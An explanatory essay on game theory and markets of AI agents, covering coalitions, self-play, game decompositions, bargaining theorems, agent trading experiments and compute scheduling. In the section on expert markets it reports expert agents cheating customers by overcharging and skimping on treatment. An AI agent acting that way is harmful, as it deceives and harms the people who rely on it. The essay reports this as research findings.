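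Real third players can also form coalitions. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each name a partner. If two of them name each other, they each get 1 and the third loses 2. Otherwise, everyone gets 0. The total is zero in every outcome, yet any two agents have a strong incentive to name each other. Alice can guarantee herself no more than −2, since Bob and Carol may name each other whatever she does. The same is true of the other two, so the guarantees add up to −6 rather than zero, which leaves plenty of room for negotiation.

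If the agents can also pay each other, no pairing is stable. If Alice and Bob agree to pair up and keep 1 each, Carol, who would lose 2, can offer Bob 1.5 of the 2 they would win by pairing instead. Alice can then outbid Carol, and so on. However the agents divide the winnings, some pair can do better by making a new deal.

Language-model agents make and break alliances of this sort. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a conquest game in which players race to achieve secret objectives and may negotiate in private, but cannot enforce a deal. They ran more than 1,100 games, some with human players, and collected over 16,000 private conversations. The human players were significantly less reliable partners than the models. Changing only the instructions on how to negotiate raised the agents' win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%. If only one player can win, one player's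 victory is everyone else's defeat, and with just two players there would be nothing to negotiate about.

### Self-play, from chess to language models

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. In a two-player zero-sum game, this is a way to search for a minimax strategy, which is safe against every opponent, including people the agent has never played. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way, without studying human games. Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat professionals at two-player no-limit poker in 2017 with a strategy it computed by playing against itself and reducing its regret.

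In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate, ally and betray each other. With that many players, the guarantees for two-player zero-sum games no longer hold, even when the scoring divides a fixed number of points. Agents trained only by self-play can settle on conventions that work well with copies of themselves but badly with people. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) says researchers have observed this mismatch in Diplomacy. In 2022 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta added human data to the training by penalizing their agent for straying too far from a model of how people play. Their program Cicero, which combined a planning algorithm with a language model so that it could negotiate, reached human-level play.

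Cornelisse and colleagues used simulated driving to measure how much human data an agent needs. Drivers have their own destinations but rely on shared habits, such as who waits at a narrow gap. The researchers first trained a model to imitate a small sample of human driving. They trained a second model by self-play, with a simple reward for reaching its goal without an accident and a penalty for departing from the imitator's choices. For comparison, they trained a third by self-play alone. They then tested the models in traffic where all other vehicles followed recorded human routes.

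The self-play model trained without human data caused collisions in 2.1% of the test scenes. Adding thirty minutes of human driving data reduced this to 0.7%. A leading imitation method, trained on 52 days of recordings, caused collisions in 1.6%. But when all the cars in a scene ran the same model, the two self-play models completed their trips about equally often, in roughly 97% of cases. This would be expected if each had learned a workable convention but only one of the conventions suited people. The collision tests were limited because the recorded drivers could not react to the car under test. The model trained with human data also left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes against 0.6%.

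Researchers have recently begun to train language models by self-play, mostly on zero-sum games. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had a single model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a negotiation game to improve its general reasoning. This training raised the average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training against a fixed opponent helped less, because the model learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses and then stopped improving.

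*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach by having a language model write new games, which other programs then checked. This produced 26 new games and 336 variants. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on games that a larger model had played against itself raised its average on 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5, and self-play then raised it to 64.9. The games account for only part of the gain, since training on the same amount of non-game reasoning data from the larger model raised the average to 60.8.

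In the negotiation game described in *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), which comes from the same collection that SPIRAL uses, players exchange five types of resource and value them differently, so both can often gain from a swap. SPIRAL and GameSmith both score negotiation as a win for one side and a loss for the other, or as a draw, so the trainer can't reward both players for a trade that helps them both. A model trained on these scores is rewarded for coming out ahead of its partner, but not for making the total larger. We can therefore infer little from its gains in reasoning about how it would behave in a game like Share and Hoard. Liu and colleagues leave cooperative games to future work.

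In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models on games in which the total payoff can vary. In one game, two agents divide hats, books and balls. Each item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and both agents know all the values. Each agent submits a claim, and if the claims exceed the supply, the agents get shares in proportion to what they claimed. Suppose the only items are one hat, worth 10 to Alice and 1 to Bob, and one book, worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob. If both agents claim everything, each gets half of each item, for a payoff of 5.5. If each claims only the item it values more, each gets 10. But each agent has an incentive to claim everything, because it gets 10.5 if the other claims only one item.

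When each agent was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to increase its own reward, average rewards converged to the level of greedy play. This happened with several open-source models and in all three games the researchers tried. The models started out fairly cooperative, so the training made them greedy.

Piche and colleagues then changed the learning rule, using a method called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action that turned out better than expected for the agent itself. The new rule adds a term that multiplies how well the agent has recently been doing by how much its action helps the other agent. The agent therefore learns to reciprocate, favoring actions that help the other agent when things have gone well and actions that hurt it when they have gone badly. Agents trained this way achieved higher total payoffs and did not let greedy agents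 exploit them. The rule requires knowing both agents' rewards during training, though not afterward, and developers who train their agents separately may not be willing to share them.

### Splitting a game into shared and conflicting parts

Any two-player game is partly a common project and partly a contest, and there is a simple way to separate the two. Let *A* be the table of Alice's payoffs and *B* the table of Bob's, in a common unit such as money. Kalai and Kalai write the game as the sum of a shared part, in which both players get (*A + B*)/2, and a conflict part, in which Alice gets (*A − B*)/2 and Bob gets the negative of that. The shared part is a game of pure common interest, and the conflict part is zero-sum. For Share and Hoard, the split looks like this:

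| Outcome | Payoffs (Alice, Bob) | Shared part, for each | Conflict part, for Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | 4, 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Only Alice shares | 0, 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Only Bob shares | 3, 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both hoard | 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |

If the original game's total payoff is constant, the shared part is the same in every outcome, so only the conflict part matters. In Share and Hoard, the shared part is highest when both agents share, but in the conflict part, hoarding gives each agent 1.5 more than sharing, whatever the other does. An agent that cares only about finishing ahead will therefore always hoard, and two such agents end up with 2 each.

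Kalai and Kalai also use the split to propose what each player should receive if they can sign binding agreements and pay each other. Each player gets the highest payoff in the shared part, plus its minimax value in the conflict part. Alice and Bob each get 4 + 0 = 4, so they share and neither pays the other.

Payments become necessary when the players are less evenly matched. In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second $1, and if they go to the same place they divide the customers equally. Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and earn $300 and $100. If the second vendor went to the airport instead, the total would rise from $400 to $680, but the second would earn only $80. The highest shared payoff is $340 each, and the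 conflict part is worth $100 to the first vendor, so the proposed division is $440 and $240. The first vendor therefore takes the beach and pays the second $160. Without payments, the vendors could toss a coin each day for the beach and average $420 and $140, or $560 in total.

The conflict part accounts for threats. In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), Kalai and Kalai describe it as a hypothetical contest in which each player shows how far it could outplay the other. The players don't need to hold this contest, but its value determines who pays whom. The proposal assumes that the players can make binding agreements and that they value money in proportion to its amount. It also assumes only two players, because the minimax value of the conflict part doesn't exist for more. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) defines a value for a wider range of games, and this value matches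 Kalai and Kalai's when there are two players.

Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, divide games differently, into potential, harmonic and nonstrategic parts, based on what each agent gains when it alone changes its action. In the potential part, each agent's gain equals the change in a single number assigned to each outcome. The harmonic part contains cycles, as in matching pennies, where some agent always wants to switch. The nonstrategic part consists of payoffs that depend only on what the other agents do, so it gives no agent a reason to act differently.

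Share and Hoard has no harmonic part. We can assign the number 1 to the outcome where both agents share, 2 to the outcome where both hoard, and 0 to the others. Whenever one agent switches, the number changes by exactly that agent's gain or loss. For instance, Alice loses 1 by hoarding when Bob shares, and the number falls from 1 to 0. This makes it a potential game, and simple learning methods are known to converge in such games. But they may converge to either both sharing or both hoarding, because neither agent can gain by switching alone from either outcome. The number is higher when both hoard, even though the total payoff is higher when both share.

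The difference comes from the nonstrategic part. Averaged over her own two actions, Alice gets 3.5 when Bob shares and 1 when he hoards. Bob alone controls whether she gets the extra 2.5, which doesn't count toward his own payoff. Adding 3 to each agent's payoff whenever the other hoards would change only the nonstrategic part, but the total would then be 10 if both hoarded and 8 if both shared.

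## How much payoff do AI agents create when they trade?

Suppose a bike is worth 30 to its owner, Alice, and 70 to Bob, and each of them has an AI agent that bargains faithfully on their behalf. If the agents agree on a price *p*, Alice gains *p* − 30 and Bob gains 70 − *p*. Together they gain

(*p* − 30) + (70 − *p*) = 40.

The sale creates a total payoff of 40 at any price. The price only determines how Alice and Bob split it. So if they are certain to reach a deal, haggling is a constant-sum game. But if they fail to agree, Alice keeps the bike, Bob keeps his money, and neither gains anything. The interaction as a whole is general-sum, because the total can be either 40 or 0.

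Tough bargaining can therefore benefit one side while lowering the total. Suppose Alice's agent could sell for 50 with certainty but holds out for 60, which cuts the chance of a sale to 70%. Alice's average gain rises from 20 to 21, but Bob's falls from 20 to 7, so the average total drops from 40 to 28.

### A market in employees' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tried this kind of haggling with real goods. In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting the employees.

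Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, meaning that the participants met afterward to exchange the goods its agents had traded. Those agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

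Opus agents got better prices than agents running Haiku, a weaker model. On average, they sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, in markets where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when an Opus agent sold it and $38 when a Haiku agent did. The higher price moved $27 from the buyer to the seller but didn't change their combined payoff.

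Participants with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku agents. Extra deals can raise the total payoff, but in a mixed market an Opus agent may be taking deals that a Haiku agent would otherwise have made. Testing whether better agents create more payoff therefore requires comparing whole markets. Anthropic recorded 782 deals across all four markets. The all-Opus market whose deals counted had 186, and the other three averaged about 199. Two of those three included Haiku agents, so these figures are not evidence that stronger agents made more deals overall.

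The $4,000 is what the buyers paid, not the surplus the trades created. The surplus depends on how much more each item was worth to its buyer than to its seller, and Anthropic reported no figure for it. Some deals may have lowered the total payoff. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, and a second snowboard is probably worth less to him than the first.

When Anthropic asked the participants whether they would pay for such a service, 46% said yes, which suggests that they got something out of it, though they were volunteers spending the company's money. They didn't notice the differences in price. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the Opus deals 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a gap that could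 easily be due to chance.

### Agents that misjudge their owners

The agents in Project Deal knew only what they had learned from an interview of less than ten minutes. Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (September 2026), used a more controlled market to measure how much this limited knowledge mattered. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about their reading. Their agents then pitched, haggled and made deals on an open trading floor. The goal was for everyone to take home a book they would enjoy.

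Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the one the participant's agent would have given. The two agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considered this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, but agents still got their owners' preferences wrong in nearly two pairs out of five.

Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they represented. Skilled bargaining can't make up for that missing information. Suppose Alice has a thriller and Bob has a cookbook. Alice's agent estimates that the cookbook is worth 3 more to her than the thriller, but it is actually worth 5 less. Bob's agent correctly estimates that he would gain 4 from a swap. The agents calculate a joint gain of 7 and trade at once, but the total payoff actually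 falls by 1.

Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had also had no significant effect on its prices once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had named in their interviews. But a better result for one agent may be a worse one for its partner, so it doesn't necessarily mean a higher total payoff.

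### Why private values put full efficiency out of reach

An agent that knows exactly what its owner wants usually doesn't know what the other side wants, and it has a reason to hide its owner's preferences. Bob's agent, for example, would weaken its bargaining position by announcing that the bike is worth 70 to him. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can guarantee the full surplus under these conditions.

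Take a seller whose cost *c* and a buyer whose value *v* are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The cost is what the good is worth to the seller, and each side knows only its own number. An ideal trading rule would have four properties:

1. The good changes hands whenever *v* is greater than *c*.
2. Neither side can gain by misstating its number.
3. Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
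4. Nobody outside the deal has to put in money.

According to the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, no rule has all four properties. The theorem applies when the seller's cost and the buyer's value are independent, their possible ranges overlap, and every number in each range can occur.

For this example, the proof is simple arithmetic. Under a rule with the first property, a buyer with value *v* gets the good with probability *v*/100, the chance that the seller's cost is lower. A buyer with value *v* + 1 could claim that her value is *v*, receive the same treatment, and gain 1 more whenever the sale goes through. She therefore has reason to report her true value only if doing so gives her an expected gain at least *v*/100 higher than that of a buyer with value *v*. Starting from a value of zero, these differences add up to an expected gain of at least about *v*²/200 for a buyer with value *v*,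 which averages 16.7 over all possible buyers.

By the same argument, the seller gets at least 16.7 on average, so the rule must give the buyer and seller at least 33.3 in total per meeting. But the largest surplus that trade can create, *v* − *c* when that is positive and zero otherwise, averages only 16.7, so an outside party would have to supply the other half.

Without a subsidy, the traders must give up some worthwhile sales. Suppose each submits a sealed price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's bid is at least the seller's ask. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 8⅓ and the seller asks 2*c*/3 + 25, where *v* is what the item is worth to the buyer and *c* is what it is worth to the seller. For the bike, Bob bids 55 and Alice asks 45, so they trade at 50. If the bike were worth only 50 to Bob, he would bid 41⅔ and they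 wouldn't trade, even though a trade would have created a total payoff of 20.

In this equilibrium, the two trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25. So they miss the sales with the smallest gains, but they achieve 27/32 (about 84%) of the maximum surplus on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no rule without a subsidy can do better in this example.

The theorem still allows a higher total payoff in several cases. If everyone knows that the buyer's value is above 60 and the seller's cost is below 40, both always gain by trading at a fixed price of 50. In a large market, each trader has little influence on the price and so gains little by hiding its value, which keeps the lost surplus small. Two agents that always told the truth could also achieve the whole surplus, but either owner could then do better by switching to an agent that sometimes lied.

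### Efficiency in laboratory markets

An experimenter can measure surplus by assigning the traders' values. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith published a series of experiments in which he told each seller a cost and each buyer a value for an unnamed good, then let them trade. Because the experimenter knows every cost and value, they can easily calculate allocative efficiency, which is the surplus achieved divided by the largest surplus achievable.

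*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) used this method to compare five sets of trading rules. Four buyers had values of 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each could trade once per period and knew only its own value or cost. The largest possible surplus is 120, reached when the three highest-value buyers trade with the three lowest-cost sellers, in any pairing.

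More deals would not increase the total payoff. All eight agents could trade if the buyer at 100 bought from the seller at 85, the buyer at 90 from the seller at 65, and so on down. Each of these four sales creates some payoff, but the total is only 15 + 25 + 25 + 20 = 85. Making a fourth sale means including a buyer who values the good too little and a seller whose cost is too high. This is another reason counting deals, as in Project Deal, is a poor way to measure payoff.

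Chupilkin ran the market with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model traded in ten separate markets under each set of rules, and each market lasted five periods.

| Rules | How a sale happens | Share of maximum surplus | Sales per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | Everyone submits a sealed price, and the market matches the highest bids with the lowest asks | 88.6% | 2.55 |
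| Continuous double auction | Agents arrive one at a time and accept a standing offer, post a new one or pass | 71.5% | 2.42 |
| Posted offers | Sellers post prices, and each buyer picks one or passes | 66.5% | 1.52 |
| Posted bids | Buyers post prices, and each seller picks one or passes | 66.2% | 1.41 |
| Bilateral bargaining | Buyers and sellers meet in random pairs, and each names one price | 56.4% | 1.91 |

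Bilateral bargaining produced more sales than posted prices but less surplus, partly because random pairing often puts a high-value buyer with a high-cost seller, or a low-value buyer with a low-cost one. Even agents that never missed a worthwhile sale would achieve only 101 of the 120, or 84%, averaged over all possible pairings. The match with the figure for the sealed-price equilibrium above is a coincidence. So about 16 of the 44 percentage points lost in bilateral bargaining come from the pairing, and about 28 come from agents failing to agree once they had met.

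The rules also determined who got most of the surplus. The side that posted prices got the smaller share: buyers received 83.7% of the surplus when sellers posted prices, but only 14.3% when buyers posted them. Chupilkin attributes this to agents on the posting side often making their offers attractive enough to be accepted, which gave most of the gain to the other side. The total surplus was almost the same in both cases.

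No model was consistently good or bad at trading. Gemini achieved 100% in the call market but 35.2% in the continuous double auction. Claude Sonnet achieved 81.4% in the continuous double auction but only 33.2% in bilateral bargaining, where Gemini reached 81.0%, close to the limit set by random pairing. These results come from a single set of values and costs, and the models are about a year old. The differences between trading rules are still large, and scarcity and differences in taste can't explain them because the values and costs never changed.

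Stock exchanges use the continuous double auction. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt one of Smith's experiments with such an auction, using 11 buyers and 11 sellers whose values and costs ran from $0.75 to $3.25. At a price of $2.00, six buyers and six sellers would want to trade. The market displayed the highest bid and the lowest ask so far. Agents took turns in random order to improve on one of these prices or accept the other side's price. Each market ran for five rounds of 300 turns.

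Struski and colleagues tested three models in ten markets each. GPT-5.4 mini did best: its efficiency rose from 0.79 in the first round to 0.91 in the fifth. Gemini 3.1 Pro's efficiency ranged from 0.58 to 0.83, and the full-size GPT-5.4's from 0.36 to 0.67. The researchers did not design the experiment to test the effect of model size, and they caution against reading much into the smaller model's success.

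GPT-5.4 agents missed sales by holding out for a few cents. They kept improving their offers by $0.01 and nearly always waited until the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask had almost closed before accepting one. They ran out of time, averaging only two to four sales per round. Agents that haggle like this risk losing a sale to get a larger share of it. More turns would probably have led to more sales, as Struski and colleagues acknowledge, though they point out that a slow market is less efficient in the meantime. By the fifth round, GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 6.2 sales, slightly more than the efficient number, so their remaining loss can't simply come from too few sales, and some of the wrong agents must have been trading.

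Struski and colleagues say these markets allocate goods less efficiently than markets of people, but they don't report the efficiency of Smith's human markets, only the number of sales, the average price and the spread of prices around $2.00. By the fifth round, the spread had fallen to 3.5% among people and 11.7% among GPT-5.4 mini agents. But prices mostly affect who gets the surplus, and a market with scattered prices can still be efficient if the sellers with the lowest costs and the buyers who value the goods most are the ones who trade. Averaged over the five rounds, GPT-5.4's prices were less scattered than Gemini's (19% against 24%), yet its efficiency was lower (0.53 against 0.70). The prices do support Struski and colleagues' warning that a price above the competitive level is not by itself evidence of price-fixing by sellers, since these agents often fail to reach the competitive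 price on their own.

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem accounts for little of the loss in a market with 22 traders. It matters more when a few agents bargain directly, as in the game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Three players each start with ten chips of every color. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other color. Players take turns offering chips of one color for chips of another, with nine offers in all. If a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, moving it from the first to the second creates $0.70, and the second can pay in green chips.

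Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people to play for real money, then gave the same starting positions to two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and to a program written for the game. They computed the largest total gain that would leave no player worse off than at the start. In the version with three colors, groups of people achieved 59% of this maximum and groups of language models achieved 62%. GPT-4o did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro. The program achieved between 74% and 80% of the maximum across the versions of the game.

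The program was also the most selfish player. It weighted its own gain from each possible offer by the chance that somebody would accept, and it revised its estimates of the other players' values after each response. Other players often rejected its offers. The language models made cautious offers that other models usually accepted, but they ended up with a lower total. A selfish trader has a reason to look for chips that other players value very differently than it does, because a large gap leaves room for a large gain of its own. Trading those chips also raises the total. Selfish trading can therefore produce a higher total even when more offers are rejected.

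### When a larger share means a smaller total

In other negotiations, an agent can raise its own gain only by making the total smaller. Suppose Alice has several units of good X, each worth 1 to her and 3 to Bob. Bob has several units of good Y, each worth 3 to Alice and 1 to him. They agree in principle to swap two X for two Y, but then Alice's agent demands the two Y for one X.

| Swap | Alice's gain | Bob's gain | Total |
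|---|---|---|---|
| 1 X for 1 Y | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 X for 2 Y | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 X for 2 Y | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Alice gains 1 from the change and Bob loses 3. He may still accept, because his remaining payoff of 1 is better than nothing. The total falls because Alice keeps a unit of X that is worth more to Bob than to her. If they could also use money, she would do better to hand over both units and ask for a payment of, say, 2, which would give her 6 and Bob 2. Changing the price in the bike sale only moves money between the two people, but in barter the only way to take a larger share is to change which goods are traded, and that can lower the total.

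In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) call such a demand an extractive counteroffer. They tested ten recent language models, each bargaining with a copy of itself, to see whether agents do better when they know more about each other. In the barter game, every agent knew its own values. In some negotiations it also knew which good the other agent preferred, and in others it knew the other agent's exact values. The agents could exchange up to eight messages, and each model played 90 markets under each condition.

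Knowing a partner's exact values helped some models and hurt others. GPT-6 Sol achieved 97.7% of the maximum total when it knew only which good its partner preferred, but 90.8% when it knew the exact values. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 72.1% to 85.6%. In markets where the second agent had the better opportunities for extraction, GPT-6 Sol made 1.50 extractive counteroffers per negotiation when it knew the exact values, up from 0.63. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total, while the first agent's fell by 22.5%.

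These counteroffers don't always lower the final total. GPT-6 Luna made more of them when it knew the exact values, but its total was still higher, at 79.0% instead of 68.9%. Exact values can also help an agent find good trades, and this benefit grows with the number of possible trades. With two goods, an agent only needs to know which one the other agent prefers. With ten goods, nine of the ten models achieved a higher total when they knew the exact values, and GPT-6 Sol's total hardly changed.

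Erdogan and colleagues also had the models bargain over the price of a single good, as in the bike sale. They scored each agreement by

4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*)/(*v* − *c*)²,

which is 1 for an equal split and close to 0 if one side gets almost everything. A failure to agree counts as 0. For the bike, a price of 50 scores 1 and a price of 65 scores 0.44, though both create a surplus of 40. The score therefore measures fairness as well as efficiency, and the two can move in opposite directions. When Grok 4.7 agents learned each other's exact numbers, their average score fell from 0.71 to 0.17 in negotiations of up to six messages. But their rate of agreement rose from 80% to 100%. They divided the surplus very unequally, but they no longer lost any of it.

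In a double auction, agents achieved less surplus when they knew every buyer's exact value and every seller's exact cost than when they knew only the rankings. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one final sealed price. The market paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on, and a pair traded only if the bid was at least as high as the ask. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the maximum surplus when they knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, and 64.1% when they knew the exact values and costs. For Grok 4.7 agents, the share fell from 97.4% to 62.1%.

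The bike sale shows how this can happen. Alice's agent may ask for 65 if it knows that Bob would pay up to 70, and Bob's agent may offer 35 if it knows that Alice would take 30. Each is trying to take most of the surplus of 40. They act simultaneously and only once, so neither finds out in time that the other is doing the same. With full information, sellers running on all ten models asked for more above their costs, and buyers running on nine of the ten bid further below their values. So although private values rule out guaranteed efficiency, revealing them doesn't guarantee it either, because the agents then know more exactly how much they can demand.

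Erdogan and colleagues repeated the comparison with pairs of different models. In the auctions, all six pairings again did worse with full information. In barter, the results depended on the pair, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 gained the most from exact values. Longer conversations could partly replace disclosure. Allowing twelve messages instead of two raised the total for GPT-5.1 agents by 30.6 percentage points when they knew only their own values, and by 2.8 points when they knew everything from the start.

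### Goods whose quality the buyer can't judge

In all of these experiments, the buyer knows what it is getting. But a real bike may have a cracked frame that only the seller knows about. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) studied a severe form of this problem, in which a customer relies on an expert both to diagnose a fault and to fix it, as people often do with a mechanic or a doctor.

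In their market, four expert agents compete for four customer agents, all running on GPT-5.1. Each customer has a big or a small problem with equal probability, and solving it is worth 10. A thorough treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem. A cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small problem. A customer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

An expert can cheat by charging the thorough price for the cheap treatment. If the cheap treatment solves the problem, the overcharge only moves money from the customer to the expert. If an expert uses the cheap treatment on a big problem, the expert saves 4 but the customer loses a solution worth 10, so the total payoff falls by 6. Using the thorough treatment on a small problem wastes 4. If everyone takes part, the expected total for the eight agents is 12 when experts always use the cheap treatment and 24 when every customer gets the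 right one.

When the agents met only once, most of these markets broke down because customers stayed away. They worked when a liability rule forced experts to solve the customer's problem, or when Erlei and Meub gave the experts a preference for efficient outcomes. Over 16 rounds, experts cut their prices and most customers entered the market, but experts without a stated concern for others kept trying to cheat.

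The customer agents made this easier by looking at how low the prices were rather than at the experts' profit margins. When customers can see which treatment they received, they can tell from the margins which treatment an expert has reason to choose. An expert who charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the thorough one earns 1 either way, so has no reason to choose the wrong one. If the expert lowers the thorough price to 6, the offer looks better, but the expert then profits only from the cheap treatment.

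## When agents compete for compute, is one agent's gain another's loss?

In the short run, one agent's gain in computing time often is another's loss. A provider can't install more processors in an afternoon, so once its machines are busy, it can start Alice's job sooner only by making Bob's wait. Demand has also grown fast. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many AI models, processed 0.4 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) a week in December 2024 and 27.0 trillion a week in March 2026. Some of this growth may have come from users switching from other services, but the paper describes the overall pressure on computing capacity as a crisis of supply and demand.

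Places in a queue are zero-sum. Suppose *n* requests are waiting, and define a request's priority as the fraction of the other requests that it goes ahead of. The first request has priority 1 and the last has priority 0. The priorities add up to *n*/2 in any order, so moving one request forward must move others back by the same total amount. *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to design a market for faster service. If priority is worth the same to every user, the total payoff is also fixed.

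The total payoff can change if some jobs are more urgent than others, if the agents need the machines at different times, if requests take less work when they share a machine, or if the provider adds capacity.

### Urgent jobs and different peaks

Suppose Alice's agent is answering a customer who is waiting, while Bob's is preparing a report for tomorrow. An hour's delay costs Alice 5 and Bob 1. One of them has to wait an hour, but the total cost is 1 if Bob waits and 5 if Alice does. If Bob is first in line, Alice can pay him to swap places and both gain, as they did when she bought GPU-hours that were worth 3 to her and 1 to him.

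When agents are busy at different times, both can gain from sharing without either paying the other. Suppose Alice needs 80 GPUs by day and 20 at night, Bob needs 20 by day and 80 at night, and each owns 50. If they keep their GPUs separate, each can use only 50 at the busy time and 20 at the quiet time. If they pool them, each can use all 80 at the busy time and still have 20 at the quiet time. The total is still 100 GPUs, but the 30 that each agent left idle for half the day are now used by the other.

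This gain disappears if both agents need 80 GPUs by day and 20 at night. Together they would need 160 by day, and an even split of the pool would again give them 50 each. Agents that serve offices in the same time zone may well have this problem.

### Requests that share a machine

How much useful work a processor does in an hour depends on which requests it handles together. To generate each token of a language model's output, the processor has to read the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, from memory. It can then use them for several requests at the same time, which is called batching. Until the processor runs short of memory or arithmetic capacity, adding Bob's request to a batch slows Alice's only a little.

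Caching produces another shared gain. Before a model starts its answer, it processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results, called keys and values, in a cache. A second request that begins with the same text can reuse them. If Alice and then Bob each ask a 100-token question about the same 3,000-token manual, the machine processes 3,000 + 100 + 100 = 3,200 tokens instead of 6,200. Everyone waiting behind them is also served sooner, because the machine finishes both requests faster.

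But the cache has limited space. If the machine handles Carol's long, unrelated request between the other two, it may have to delete what it stored about the manual and process the manual again for Bob. So the order of the queue affects how much work the machine does, as well as who waits.

Harris and colleagues measured the effect on a single GPU running a model with 32 billion parameters, with 1,024 requests waiting. They compared grouping requests that share text with sorting them by users' bids. On one set of requests about long articles, sorting by bid made the average wait for the first token 12 times as long. On records of a software-engineering agent's work, where each request continues an earlier one, it made the wait 2.4 times as long. On a set of short prompts that all fit in the cache, the order made no difference to the average wait.

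### New capacity

Over months or years, providers can build more capacity. Suppose another GPU-hour would cost the provider 2 and is worth 3 to Alice. If she buys it at a price between 2 and 3, both she and the provider gain, and Bob keeps all his hours. The total payoff rises by 1, which is the hour's value to Alice minus the 2 that the chips, electricity and labor were worth in other uses.

He and colleagues cite a projection by the International Energy Agency that the world's data centers will double their electricity use by 2030. This suggests a large expansion, although the projection covers all data centers, not only those for AI. Even if supply grows this much, agents can still end up competing for every hour of compute if demand grows faster. Alice's extra demand may also raise the price Bob pays until the new machines are ready.

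### Dividing processors and memory

A computing job usually needs several resources at once, so a scheduler has to decide what an equal share means. Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues proposed a rule for this in *Dominant Resource Fairness* (2011), and many later schedulers have built on it. In their example, a cluster has 9 CPUs and 18 GB of memory. Each of Alice's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, and each of Bob's needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB.

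If they split the cluster in half, each gets 4.5 CPUs and 9 GB. Alice can run two tasks, because a third would bring her memory use to 12 GB. Bob can run only one, because two would take 6 CPUs. Together they leave 4 CPUs and 9 GB idle, enough for each to run one more task. But Bob has most of the spare memory and Alice has most of the spare CPUs. If Alice trades Bob 1.5 CPUs for 3 GB, she can run three tasks and he can run two.

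Ghodsi and colleagues' rule reaches this result without any bargaining. An agent's dominant resource is the one of which it uses the largest fraction. One of Alice's tasks uses 1/9 of the CPUs and 2/9 of the memory, so her dominant resource is memory. Bob's is CPUs, because one of his tasks uses 1/3 of the CPUs and 1/18 of the memory. Whenever there is room, the scheduler starts a task for the agent with the smallest dominant share, which tends to make the two shares equal. If Alice runs *x* tasks and Bob runs *y*, their dominant shares are equal when

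2*x*/9 = *y*/3, or *y* = 2*x*/3.

Their tasks then use *x* + 3*y* = 3*x* CPUs, so the 9 CPUs run out when *x* = 3 and *y* = 2. Each agent has two thirds of its dominant resource.

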